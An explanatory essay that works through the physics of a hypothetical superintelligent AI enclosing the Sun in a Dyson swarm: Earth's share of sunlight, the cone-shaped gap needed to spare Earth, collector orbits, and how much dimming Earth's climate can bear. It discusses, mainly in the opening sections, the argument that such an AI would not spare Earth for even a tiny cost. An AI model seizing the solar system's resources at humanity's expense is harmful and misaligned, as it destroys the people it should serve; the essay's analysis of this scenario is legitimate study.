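# What it would cost an AI harvesting the Sun to keep Earth habitable: the energy and matter budget

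## The Sun's output, swarms of collectors, and Earth's share of the light

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical collection of very many separate solar collectors around a star that together catch much of its light. The idea comes from astronomy. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might want as much energy as it could get, and the Sun is by far the largest source of power in the solar system. A swarm around the Sun could leave Earth in the dark, or its builder could keep Earth lit and alive by giving up some sunlight, material and time. How much of each is mostly a question of physics and engineering, which people can study without knowing what an AI would want.

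Public discussion of how much energy an AI would give up to spare Earth usually starts from the fraction 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Earth covers about that much of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for Earth. The figure became well known through an argument on Twitter in September 2024. Some effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, held that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's resources and would leave the planet alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied with *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which appeared on MIRI's website. He compared leaving the hole to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire,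 for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to send the money.

Yudkowsky replied that in a large solar system, leaving the hole would require an AI to give up very little, but still something, and that an agent with no interest in Earth would not give up even that. He also argued against the hope that people could buy their sunlight through trade. Comparative advantage is the economists' result that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. It does not imply that people could use Earth's sunlight to make anything an AI would value more than what it could make from the same light. The relevant measure of what the AI gives up is therefore the value of its best alternative use of the light.

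Yudkowsky's argument holds if keeping Earth habitable would take any of the AI's energy or matter, however little. The amount matters for an AI that cares about Earth a little, because such an AI might give up a small amount but not a large one.

### From Dyson's proposal to the swarm

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that astronomers look for heat from other civilisations. Two other physicists had just proposed listening for radio signals. Dyson suggested looking for heat as well because a civilisation that uses a great deal of energy gives off heat whether or not it is trying to communicate.

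Dyson argued that any civilisation astronomers find has probably existed for millions of years, and that by then the supply of matter and energy will have limited its growth. In a system like ours, he took the limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an industry a trillionfold in roughly 3,000 years, which is a very short time in the life of a star. He therefore expected an old technological species to live in an "artificial biosphere" surrounding its star. He made no forecast for our own solar system, and offered the scenario only as something that may have happened elsewhere.

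Dyson had in mind a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. Many readers instead pictured a solid ball with a star inside. He corrected them the same year when he answered letters about the paper, explaining that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" (Wright, 2020).

Wright explains why the shell would not stay in place. The gravitational pulls from all sides of a uniform hollow sphere cancel everywhere inside it, so the shell exerts no net force on the star, and the star exerts none on the shell. Nothing keeps the two centred on each other, and the pull of a distant planet can set the shell drifting until it hits the star. The pressure of sunlight on a closed shell also adds up to zero, so it cannot hold the shell in position. Thrusters could, but they would use energy and propellant.

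Buckling is a harder problem. A shell does not orbit, so it must be stiff enough to support its own weight against the star's gravity. Wright finds that a shell ten metres thick and as dense as water, whatever its radius, would need a material about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, the strongest material known. Making the shell thicker and less dense does not solve the problem. A shell with the radius of Earth's orbit, 100 kilometres thick and a tenth as dense as water, would have 1.4 times the mass of the Sun and would buckle under its own gravity.

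Separate collectors avoid all this because each one orbits the star in free fall, as a planet does. A very light collector, called a statite, does not need to orbit. Wright calculates that if a sail has a mass of about 0.8 grams per square metre, the push of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity and the sail can hang in place.

Writers still use the term "Dyson sphere" inconsistently. Wright applies it to any collection of artificial material around a star that gives off significant waste heat, while others reserve it for a solid shell and call everything else a "Dyson swarm". How much of the solar system the builder has to take apart depends on the structure's purpose. Dyson imagined a place to live, with a layer of material metres thick, but an AI might want only power, and power collectors can be far thinner.

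The hole that lets sunlight through to Earth would be a missing piece in a shell, but in a swarm it is a region that moving collectors have to stay out of. This keep-out zone is the part of the space between the Sun and Earth where a collector would block some of Earth's sunlight, and it turns with Earth around the Sun once a year.

### The Sun's output and human energy use

The solar luminosity, the Sun's total power output, is about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. For human energy use, a reader's note on an online copy of Dyson's paper gives 1.8 × 10²⁰ ergs per second in 2013, which is 18 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. The present figure is somewhat higher, though not by enough to affect the comparison:

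3.83 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 1.8 × 10¹³ W ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³

The Sun puts out about 21 trillion times as much power as humanity used in 2013. In about 1.5 microseconds, it emits as much energy as humanity used that whole year. If demand grew from 18 terawatts at Dyson's 1 percent a year, it would reach the Sun's full output in about 3,100 years, or in about 1,550 years at 2 percent.

Current plans for solar-powered computing in space are still at the bottom of this scale. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to put up to one million computing satellites in orbit around Earth. A notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), quotes the company calling them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use its star's whole output. The FCC granted part of the application on November 25 and deferred part, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX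 Plan* (2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) gives November 2040 as the deadline for the last satellite. Google has one prototype in orbit, and *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from one of the company's data-centre-class chips in space.

The SpaceX design carries 150 kilowatts of computing power, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). A million such satellites would use 150 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of humanity's current power use and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output.

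### Deriving Earth's share

Earth's share is the fraction of the Sun's output that falls on Earth. The Sun shines almost equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled one astronomical unit (AU, the mean distance from Earth to the Sun) it has spread evenly over an imaginary sphere of that radius. With d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, the sphere has an area of

4πd² ≈ 2.81 × 10²³ m²

Earth catches the light that would otherwise have passed through a flat disc of Earth's own radius, R = 6.371 × 10⁶ metres:

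πR² ≈ 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m²

The disc is the right area to use here, even though the sunlit half of the globe has twice the surface. Ground near the edge of the day side lies at a slant to the light and receives less of it per square metre, and the slant exactly makes up the difference. Dividing the disc by the sphere gives the share:

f = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Multiplying that fraction by the Sun's luminosity gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly ten thousand times the 18 terawatts that humans use. Dividing this power by the area of Earth's disc gives about 1,360 watts per square metre, which agrees with satellite measurements above the atmosphere.

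Climate calculations mostly use a smaller figure, 340 watts per square metre, which is the incoming sunlight averaged over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30 percent of this and absorbs the rest, about 240 watts per square metre.

Yudkowsky took the figure in the MIRI essay, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, from GPT-o1, an OpenAI language model, and added a footnote that checks only its order of magnitude. The figure is geometrically sound, and can be reproduced by using Earth's equatorial radius of 6,378 kilometres instead of its mean radius. The true share rises and falls by about 3 percent over the year because Earth's orbit is slightly oval, and counting the upper atmosphere as part of the disc would add a few percent.

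It also does not depend on how good the collectors are. Suppose every collector turns a fraction η of the light it catches into useful power, and call the solar luminosity L. A complete swarm has ηL to spend. If it lets Earth's light through, it loses ηfL. As a fraction of the swarm's income the loss is

ηfL / ηL = f

and η drops out. An AI with 20 percent efficient collectors and an AI with 90 percent efficient ones both lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their income, although the second loses four and a half times as many useful watts. This does assume that the collectors missing from the gap would have been about as efficient as the rest.

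How much of the Sun the swarm covers makes a bigger difference. A swarm with a covering fraction of one half, meaning that collectors block half the sky as seen from the Sun, can spare Earth without losing any sunlight, because the AI can put the collectors from Earth's patch in the empty half of the sky. If it left them out instead, it would lose about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, twice the fraction that a full swarm would lose, because its total income is half as large.

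Leaving Earth its sunlight would therefore deprive an AI of the full 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output only if the AI wanted all the light, or close to it. Yudkowsky defends this premise in the MIRI essay. He argues that an AI whose training left it with a hundred different goals would have reason to enclose the whole Sun if a little more energy would always further even one of them. If the premise is wrong, the AI would give up a smaller fraction, possibly zero.

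### Captured energy comes out again as heat

The energy a swarm captures from sunlight eventually leaves it as heat. If a collector absorbs 1,000 watts of sunlight and turns 300 of them into electricity, the other 700 watts warm the panel directly. A computer that runs on the 300 watts of electricity turns them into heat too. Once temperatures have settled, the machine has to shed all 1,000 watts as radiation, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. Captured energy that a machine radiates away as infrared light after use is called waste heat.

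Satellites face the same constraint on a small scale. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) states that the planned satellites would rely on radiative cooling and solar energy.

Wright writes the energy balance for a whole swarm as

α + ε = γ + ν

with every term a fraction of the star's output. Here α is the starlight that the swarm takes up and ε is any power it generates by other means, such as its own fusion reactors. On the other side, γ is the waste heat that escapes to space, and ν is energy that leaves in an orderly form, such as a laser beam. A swarm that lives on sunlight and sends out no powerful beams has ε = 0 and ν = 0, so γ = α. If it captures everything, it also has to radiate 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts.

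Energy storage could in principle upset the balance. Wright treats it as negligible over long periods, which seems right for a finished swarm. It might not be negligible during construction, since pulling a planet apart stores energy in the separated material. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require 800 years of the Sun's output.

The collectors absorb sunlight and release the energy as infrared light. A surface warms until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For a sphere at 2 AU, the distance Dyson chose, the Sun's output is 340 watts per square metre of outer surface. A surface that radiates well reaches that level at about 278 kelvin (5 °C), which is within Dyson's range of 200 to 300 kelvin. At 1 AU, it would be about 394 kelvin. Surfaces at these temperatures glow at wavelengths around 10 micrometres,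 which is why Dyson told astronomers to search there.

Infrared from the swarm can heat the ground but cannot replace sunlight, because it cannot drive photosynthesis. If a planet still receives sunlight through a gap, any infrared from the swarm adds to the heat it already gets. Yudkowsky's wording is consistent with this distinction, since the hole is there to let through light that the swarm has not turned into infrared. But the figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers only the light passing through the hole and leaves out whatever it would take to keep the swarm's heat away from Earth.

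### What else belongs in the budget

A full account of what it would cost to keep Earth habitable needs at least these entries:

- the sunlight that passes through the gap, and any places for collectors that the swarm has to leave empty to keep the gap open
- a possible saving, if Earth's climate can stand some dimming and needs less than its full share
- shielding, or limits on where the swarm may radiate, to keep waste heat off the planet
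- Earth's own mass, which the AI could otherwise use as building material
- the effort of keeping Earth's orbit stable and debris out of its way while other planets come apart
- cheaper substitutes for natural sunlight, or for the planet itself (800 gigawatts would be enough to run everyone's body, by Yudkowsky's reckoning)
- any delay to the swarm, or to the AI's expansion beyond the solar system

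The formula R²/4d² covers only the first entry, and only roughly, because it treats the Sun as a point, although the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. The sunlight that reaches Earth passes through a region as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other, and a collector anywhere inside it blocks some of that light. How much sunlight a swarm loses by staying out of this region depends on how far its collectors are from the Sun.

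Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light but contains a far larger fraction of the planets' total mass. Sparing Earth would therefore be a much greater sacrifice for an AI with plenty of light but too little material than for one in the opposite position.

The energy lost to delay can exceed the energy left to Earth by an even wider margin. A finished swarm that lets Earth keep its light gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If protecting Earth delayed the complete swarm by one year, the AI would lose as much sunlight as it would by leaving Earth its light for 2.2 billion years.

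## The gap a swarm must leave for Earth's sunlight

The gap has to be much larger than Earth's share of the sunlight, especially close to the Sun, because the Sun is a disc about 1.39 million kilometres wide, not a point.

### The cone between the Sun and Earth

The keep-out zone is a long cone with straight sides, so its radius ρ shrinks evenly with the distance r from the Sun:

ρ = R_sun(1 − r/d) + R_earth(r/d)

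Here R_sun is 695,700 kilometres, R_earth is 6,371 kilometres, and d is Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. The cone cuts a circle of area πρ² out of a sphere of collectors whose area is 4πr². Sunlight falls evenly on that sphere, so the fraction F of the sphere inside the cone is also the fraction of the Sun's output that escapes through the gap:

F = ρ² / 4r²

Some designs put the swarm at Mercury's distance, 0.387 AU, because the builder can take Mercury apart for material. There the numbers are

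ρ = 695,700 × 0.613 + 6,371 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 km

r = 0.387 × 149.6 million ≈ 57.9 million km

F = (429,000 ÷ 57,900,000)² ÷ 4 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

The gap lets out about 30,000 times as much sunlight as Earth receives, and the excess goes past the planet. Yudkowsky compares sparing Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his fortune. Counting all the light that escapes through the gap raises that figure to about $2.3 million.

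The loss depends strongly on how far out the collectors are:

| Distance from the Sun | Radius of the cone | Fraction of the sphere | Multiple of Earth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 970,000 |
| 0.387 AU (Mercury) | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |
| 0.7 AU | 213,000 km | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,300 |
| 0.99 AU | 13,300 km | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 |

A builder who is short of material has a reason to work close to the Sun, where the gap for Earth lets out the most light. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that a small amount of mass does the most work when it is as close to the star as the machinery can withstand, because the light there is much stronger. A complete sphere at 0.1 AU needs only a fifteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance, but the gap for Earth lets out 32 times as large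 a fraction of the light.

Engineers who design sunshades to cool Earth use the same geometry in reverse, because a shade that hides the whole Sun has to fill the cone that a swarm must leave open. *Optimal Sunshade Configurations for Space-Based Geoengineering near the Sun-Earth L1 Point* (Sánchez and McInnes, 2015) estimates a shade's radius by scaling down the Sun's radius in proportion to the shade's distance from Earth, then multiplying by the square root of the fraction of light to block. If the shade blocks all the light, the square root is 1 and the estimate becomes R_sun(1 − r/d), the first term of the cone formula. The second term accounts for Earth's width, which this quick estimate leaves out.

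*The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* (2008) does account for Earth's width. It proposes a partly transparent parasol, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, to protect the planet when the Sun has become 1.84 times as bright. The parasol needs a radius of about 16,000 kilometres to put the whole globe in the deepest part of its shadow. The cone's radius at that distance is only 13,300 kilometres today, but the Sun will swell as it ages. The cone formula gives 16,000 kilometres for a Sun about 1.4 times as wide as the present one.

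The builder could save a little light by trimming the edge of the gap. The outermost part of the cone carries only light from the rim of the Sun's disc, which is darker than the centre. Sánchez and McInnes include this darkening in their shading model. A gap with nine-tenths of the full radius lets out 19 percent less light and, by a simple standard formula for the darkening, reduces Earth's sunlight by about 14 percent.

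### An estimate that treats the Sun as a point

Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two figures for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance. The part of the sphere directly between the Sun and Earth at any one moment is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the whole, and a band that stays empty all year is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. (The post describes this second figure in words as one-hundred-thousandth, but it is nearer to one part in 25,000.)

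Both figures come from Earth's angular size as seen from the Sun, 0.005 degrees. They would be correct for a Sun with no width. With the real Sun, a gap of the first size would work like a pinhole. It would have a radius of about 2,500 kilometres, and someone on Earth looking through it would see only a small spot on the Sun:

(2,466 km ÷ 426,000 km)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

An opening 426,000 kilometres in radius would show the whole Sun to an observer at Earth's position. The pinhole would let through as much light as Earth now receives, but that light would spread over a circle more than a million kilometres in radius. Earth would get 0.003 percent of its normal sunlight, roughly a dozen times the light of a full Moon. The narrow band would give Earth more light, because it would show a thin strip across the whole width of the Sun, but still less than 1 percent of the normal amount.

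The disc geometry raises Drescher's figure for the momentary gap by a factor of nearly 30,000, to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the figure for the band by a factor of about 170, to 0.7 percent.

### Catching the light that would miss Earth

Nearly all the light that escapes through a gap at Mercury's distance misses Earth, so collectors farther out can catch it. By 0.7 AU the escaping light has spread over a circle 1.34 million kilometres in radius, while the cone of light bound for Earth has narrowed to a radius of 213,000 kilometres. A flat ring of collectors between those two radii reduces the fraction of the Sun's output lost from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. A second ring at 0.99 AU, with an inner radius of 13,300 kilometres and an outer radius of 590,000 kilometres, reduces it to 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. Further rings close to Earth would bring the loss nearer to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction that reaches Earth and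 the minimum possible if Earth keeps all its light.

The rings have areas of about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ square metres, together 0.016 percent of the main swarm's 4.2 × 10²² square metres. They recover only 0.0014 percent of the Sun's output, so each watt they recover takes about 11 times as much collector area as a watt in the main swarm. The builder gains more by putting material at Mercury's distance while any sunlight there remains uncollected, so the rings are worth building only once the main swarm is nearly complete.

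They also have to keep pace with Earth, and an ordinary orbit at 0.7 AU takes 214 days. A very light collector can go round more slowly. Sunlight pushes outward on it, and since the push and the Sun's gravity weaken with distance at the same rate, the collector moves as if the Sun had less mass. According to McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, sunlight fully supports a perfect mirror with a mass of 1.53 grams per square metre. (Wright's figure of about 0.8 grams is for a surface that absorbs the light, which gets half the push.) To take a full year at 0.7 AU, a collector needs sunlight to cancel about 66 percent of the Sun's gravity:

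1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

A mirror of about 2.3 grams per square metre meets that condition. The ring at 0.99 AU would be in an easier place, near L1, where the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets an object orbit the Sun once a year. Sánchez and McInnes design paths around that region that a sunshade can follow by slightly changing its tilt.

If the builder can make only heavy collectors, the ring at 0.7 AU has to become a belt all the way around the Sun, so that some part of it is always in the right place. The belt's area would be about 4 percent of the main swarm's, and it would recover only 0.0013 percent of the Sun's output, so a builder with any other use for the material would forgo that energy.

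### Keeping the gap open while everything moves

A collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun in 88 days, so it repeatedly overtakes Earth and its cone. No choice of free orbit lets a collector avoid the cone, because the plane of every free orbit passes through the Sun, as does the plane of Earth's orbit. The collector therefore crosses Earth's orbital plane twice per orbit, unless it stays in that plane, which is worse because it then enters the cone every time it overtakes Earth.

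**An empty band.** The builder could leave out every place that the cone passes over during the year. At Mercury's distance this is a band around the whole swarm, extending 0.42 degrees to either side of Earth's orbital plane. The fraction of a sphere that lies within an angle b of its equator is sin b, which gives

sin 0.42° ≈ 0.0074

or 0.7 percent of the swarm. That is 540 times what the cone takes up at any one moment, and in Arnault's case it would be $1.3 billion.

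One answer in *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question thread on the forum LessWrong, gives an independent estimate of this band's width. It calculates that a belt at Mercury's distance would have to be 0.8 million kilometres wide to hide the Sun from Earth completely, compared with 0.86 million from the cone formula. The reasoning is the same, and most of the difference arises because the answer uses 1.2 million kilometres for the Sun's diameter, which is too small.

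Passive mirrors on free orbits would all pass through the band, which is a problem for Drescher's suggestion that the collectors outside an empty band could be passive mirrors, like those of the 2013 swarm design that the post uses. To stay out of the band, a collector has to hover as a statite or follow a powered orbit, and if sunlight supplies the force, it must be extremely light in either case. The mirrors in the 2013 design have a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about 2,500 times too much to hover. Drescher also mentions a thinner version that needs about 10²¹ kilograms in all, which works out at 24 grams per square metre, still some 15 times too heavy.

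Lighter material seems possible. McInnes notes that an aluminium film stays reflective at a thickness of 15 nanometres, when its mass would be only 0.04 grams per square metre. That would leave almost the whole mass allowance for struts and machinery. Holding position is harder. The push of sunlight and the pull of the Sun's gravity stay balanced wherever a statite goes, so nothing brings it back if it starts to drift. McInnes shows that a dense cloud of statites can steady itself because the inner ones shade the outer ones, but the model cloud is uniform and has no gap. Statites along the edge of a band would probably have to steer.

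With sails this light, a builder can leave a much smaller gap than an empty band by making the whole swarm orbit with the same one-year period as Earth. At Mercury's distance, a collector takes a year to orbit if sunlight cancels 94 percent of the Sun's gravity, which lets it be about 6 percent heavier than a statite. Sails can also circle above or below the Sun, in planes that do not pass through it, and McInnes notes that such orbits can be stacked in parallel to reduce collisions. Heiligers and McInnes (2014), in *New families of Sun centred non Keplerian orbits over cylinders and spheres*, list one-year orbits synchronised with Earth among the uses of these displaced orbits. If every collector has a one-year orbit, the gap is a hole that travels with Earth, and the loss falls from 0.7 percent to 0.0014 percent.

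Heavier collectors have to cross Earth's orbital plane, but they can turn edge-on to the sunlight whenever they are inside the cone. About 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of them would be there at any moment, so the swarm would again lose about 10⁻⁵ of its power.

A single collector on a steep orbit at Mercury's distance would have to turn about once in 50 years, for about four hours. It crosses Earth's plane about eight times a year, and each crossing has roughly a 1 in 410 chance of falling inside the cone. If turning took an hour each way, the light lost each time would rise by about a fifth. Collectors that orbit almost in Earth's plane would pass through the cone every 116 days, for up to six and a half hours each time.

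A thin collector should point its edge at Earth rather than at the Sun's centre. The rays that pass through any one spot on their way to Earth are very nearly parallel, so a collector lined up with them blocks almost none of that light. A collector lined up with the Sun's centre still catches a little light from either side, because the Sun is 1.4 degrees wide at Mercury's distance.

This method is harder for statites to use. Earth's cone takes up to 21 hours to pass over a stationary collector. A statite that stayed edge-on for that long, with no sunlight to hold it up, would fall about 110,000 kilometres and reach 3 kilometres a second.

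**Timed orbits.** A collector never has to turn if it always crosses Earth's orbital plane outside the cone of sunlight that reaches Earth. The simplest way to do this is to choose an orbital period that divides evenly into a year. At 0.397 AU, slightly farther out than Mercury, a collector completes four orbits a year. Its positions relative to Earth then repeat every year, so if it misses the cone for one year, it misses it every year, as long as something keeps its orbit from changing.

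On a steep orbit, about 98 percent of the possible starting positions keep a collector out of the cone all year, while the other 2 percent lead into it at some point. If the builder left those places empty, the swarm could lose up to 2 percent of its light, more than with an empty band. Filling in with collectors on differently tilted orbits would bring the loss back to about 10⁻⁵ but make the traffic more complicated. Timing does not work for orbits tilted less than about 0.8 degrees from Earth's plane, which are too flat to pass above or below the cone every time, so collectors on those orbits would still have to turn.

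Drescher's second design, active dodging, is a looser version of timing. A collector with thrusters briefly moves aside when its orbit would take it into the gap. The post gives the loss as 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the cone has to be empty however the collectors avoid it, so without outer rings the loss is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ here too. A collector heading for the middle of the cone has to shift by about 430,000 kilometres. With a year's warning, a change of speed of about 4.5 metres a second is enough, because a small change in an orbit builds up into a large change in position. A second push of the same size would stop the drift afterwards.

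### Most of the steering is needed anyway

Drescher says the solar cells and thrusters for dodging would add mass and construction time, and suggests that the choice between dodging and leaving a band empty depends on whether collectors with this equipment or room for them is scarcer. But the collectors would need most of this equipment even if the builder didn't spare Earth, because a dense swarm that can't steer destroys itself.

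Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long the collectors of a full swarm would last on random orbits. A collector's first collision comes, on average, after about one orbital period divided by 2π times the covering fraction. For a full swarm, this is about two months at Earth's distance from the Sun and two weeks at Mercury's. Each crash produces fragments that cause more crashes, and Lacki's simulations suggest that this cascade could grind down a swarm at Earth's distance in a few days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a filled swarm left to itself on randomised orbits would destroy itself immediately.

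Careful arrangement of the orbits prevents collisions only up to a point. Lacki explains that circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross, because they are all great circles on one sphere. The builder can put each stream of collectors at a slightly different distance so that none meet, but this leaves most of the available space unused. If there are too many streams for that, the collectors in one have to pass through the gaps in another, and every collector needs propulsion and navigation to stay on schedule.

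A dense swarm must already schedule its collectors' movements, so it would need a navigation system even without Earth. The cone of sunlight that reaches Earth adds one more moving obstacle, which a typical collector at Mercury's distance meets once in several decades. Keeping the cone clear takes some extra turning or propellant, and a guarantee that failed collectors do not drift into it and stay there.

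### The cost in an unfinished swarm

All the losses so far assume a swarm that would otherwise catch every ray. Wright doubts that real swarms would get that far. Avoiding shadows takes ever more elaborate manoeuvres as the number of collectors grows, and collectors that avoid only collisions will often block one another's light. For many small collectors on random orbits, the fraction of starlight they catch is

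1 − e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, is the collectors' total area divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on. With τ = 1 there is enough material to cover the sphere exactly once, but because of the overlaps the swarm catches only 63 percent of the light. With τ = 3 it catches 95 percent. Wright finds that the best arrangement of a large mass usually has an optical depth of a few, so even a well-designed swarm may let a few percent of the light through. There is also very little gain per gram once a swarm uses about 10 percent of the starlight, which may lead some builders to stop well before that.

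In such a swarm, the average energy loss from the gap differs from the marginal loss. The average loss is F, the gap's proportional share of everything the swarm collects, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at Mercury's distance. The marginal loss, which is what the AI would actually give up, is how much less the swarm collects after the builder clears the gap and uses the displaced collectors elsewhere.

Suppose the builder moves the collectors out of the cone and scatters them at random over the rest of the sphere. Clearing the cone loses F(1 − e^(−τ)) of the Sun's output. The displaced collectors raise the optical depth everywhere else by about Fτ, and this recovers Fτe^(−τ). The net loss is

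F[1 − (1 + τ)e^(−τ)]

For τ = 0.1 at Mercury's distance, the net loss is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the Sun's output, or 7 × 10⁻⁷ of what the swarm collects. The displaced collectors recover 95 percent of the loss because most of the sky is still open to them. The net loss rises to 6 × 10⁻⁶ of what the swarm collects for τ = 1 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for τ = 3. The last figure is close to the full average loss, because most of the places a displaced collector could go are already in shadow.

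If steering prevents all shading, the loss is zero until the collectors fill the rest of the sphere.

Earth would also get some light through an unfinished swarm with no gap. On average, a fraction e^(−τ) of normal sunlight would reach Earth, which is 5 percent for τ = 3, 37 percent for τ = 1 and 90 percent for τ = 0.1.

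## How much dimming or heating Earth can tolerate

A swarm with no gap dims Earth gradually as it grows, and even a swarm with a gap may dim Earth slightly or warm it with waste heat. How much change is acceptable depends on what has to survive. From strictest to loosest, keeping Earth habitable could mean keeping

- today's climate, to within a degree or two
- a living biosphere in which people can still farm
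- liquid water somewhere on the planet

Astronomers usually mean the last of these when they call a planet habitable. But a planet can have liquid water on its surface and still have a climate "unfriendly to humans", as the climate modeller Eric Wolf points out in NASA's *Under the Bright Lights of an Aging Sun*.

### How sunlight sets the temperature

Earth warms or cools until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

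S(1 − A) / 4 = σT⁴

S is the sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is Earth's reflectivity, about 0.3. Dividing by 4 spreads the light that falls on Earth's disc over the whole globe, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. The left side is the absorbed sunlight, about 240 watts per square metre, so T is 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The surface is warmer, about 15 °C on average, because greenhouse gases absorb most of the heat it gives off. The radiation that escapes to space comes mainly from colder air high above the ground.

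If sunlight falls by 1 percent, Earth absorbs 2.4 watts less per square metre. Radiation depends on the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature has to fall by only a quarter of a percent to restore the balance:

255 K × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6 K

Feedbacks more than double this, because colder air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and spreading snow and sea ice reflect more light.

*Comparing different generations of idealized solar geoengineering simulations* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 20 climate models in which researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide and simultaneously dimmed the Sun by just enough to keep Earth's energy in balance. The dimming averaged 4.14 percent, with a range of 3.7 to 4.9 percent in the newer models. Quadrupling is two doublings, so dimming the Sun by about 2 percent offsets one doubling. A doubling warms Earth by roughly 3 °C in the long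 run, so a 1 percent change in sunlight changes Earth's temperature by about 1.5 °C.

A 2 percent change in sunlight alters the absorbed flux by 4.8 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide traps only about 4. Most of the difference comes from quick changes in the atmosphere. Lange and Quaas (2025), in *Adjustments to an abrupt solar forcing in the CMIP6 abrupt-solm4p experiment*, studied four models with 4 percent less sunlight. The simulated Earth lost about 10 watts per square metre at first, but changes in clouds and air temperature soon offset 3.6 watts of that loss.

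Earth's climate would stay within one or two degrees of today's if sunlight changed by no more than roughly 0.6 to 1.3 percent in either direction. An increase of that size is equivalent to 1.5 to 3 extra watts of absorbed heat per square metre.

Even if Earth's average temperature stayed steady, some regional climates would change. In the simulations that Kravitz and colleagues compared, the tropics ended up too cold and the poles too warm. This is a known drawback of space sunshades. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (2021) adopts a target of 1.7 percent dimming for such a sunshade.

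Clouds make the effect of dimming harder to predict. *Clouds dissipate quickly during solar eclipses as the land surface cools* (2024) used satellite images of three eclipses to show that low clouds over land start to disappear when the Moon hides about 15 percent of the Sun. Fewer low clouds would let more of the remaining light reach the ground and offset part of the dimming.

### Where the oceans freeze

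Ice reflects sunlight, so as a planet cools and its ice spreads, it absorbs even less heat. Beyond a certain point the ice keeps advancing until it reaches the equator, a state geologists call a snowball Earth.

Voigt and Marotzke (2009), in *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, looked for the point at which the oceans freeze over by abruptly dimming the Sun in a detailed model of the atmosphere and ocean, with today's continents and pre-industrial carbon dioxide. At 91 percent of today's sunlight, the oceans froze over. At 94 percent, sea ice reached 40 degrees of latitude, about the latitude of Madrid, and was still slowly advancing after 1,000 years.

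In a newer study, less dimming was enough to freeze the oceans. *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a different model. The oceans froze at 94 percent of today's sunlight, compared with 89.5 to 92 percent in earlier models. At 96 percent they stayed mostly open for the 2,000 years of the run, although the ice had not quite stopped growing. Obase and colleagues suspect their model is more sensitive because its cold snow is very bright, reflecting up to 85 percent of the light.

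The table gives the time from the start of the dimming until ice covers the whole ocean, if the dimming stays constant.

| Sunlight blocked | Voigt and Marotzke | Obase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | not run | no freeze in 2,000 years |
| 6% | no freeze in 1,000 years | 1,330 years |
| 9% | 480 years | 430 years |
| 13% | 285 years | not run |
| 25% | about 110 years | not run |
| 50% | about 37 years | not run |
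| nearly 100% | 14 years | not run |

Freezing speeds up as the ice spreads. In the 9 percent case, Voigt and Marotzke found that the first half of the ocean took 431 years to freeze and the second half only about 45. When they restored full sunlight with ice over 88 percent of the ocean, the ice melted. Restoring sunlight to 94 percent of its full level was enough when ice covered 34 percent of the ocean, but not once it had passed about 57 percent. Earth may therefore need more sunlight to recover from a deep dimming than it needed to stay unfrozen.

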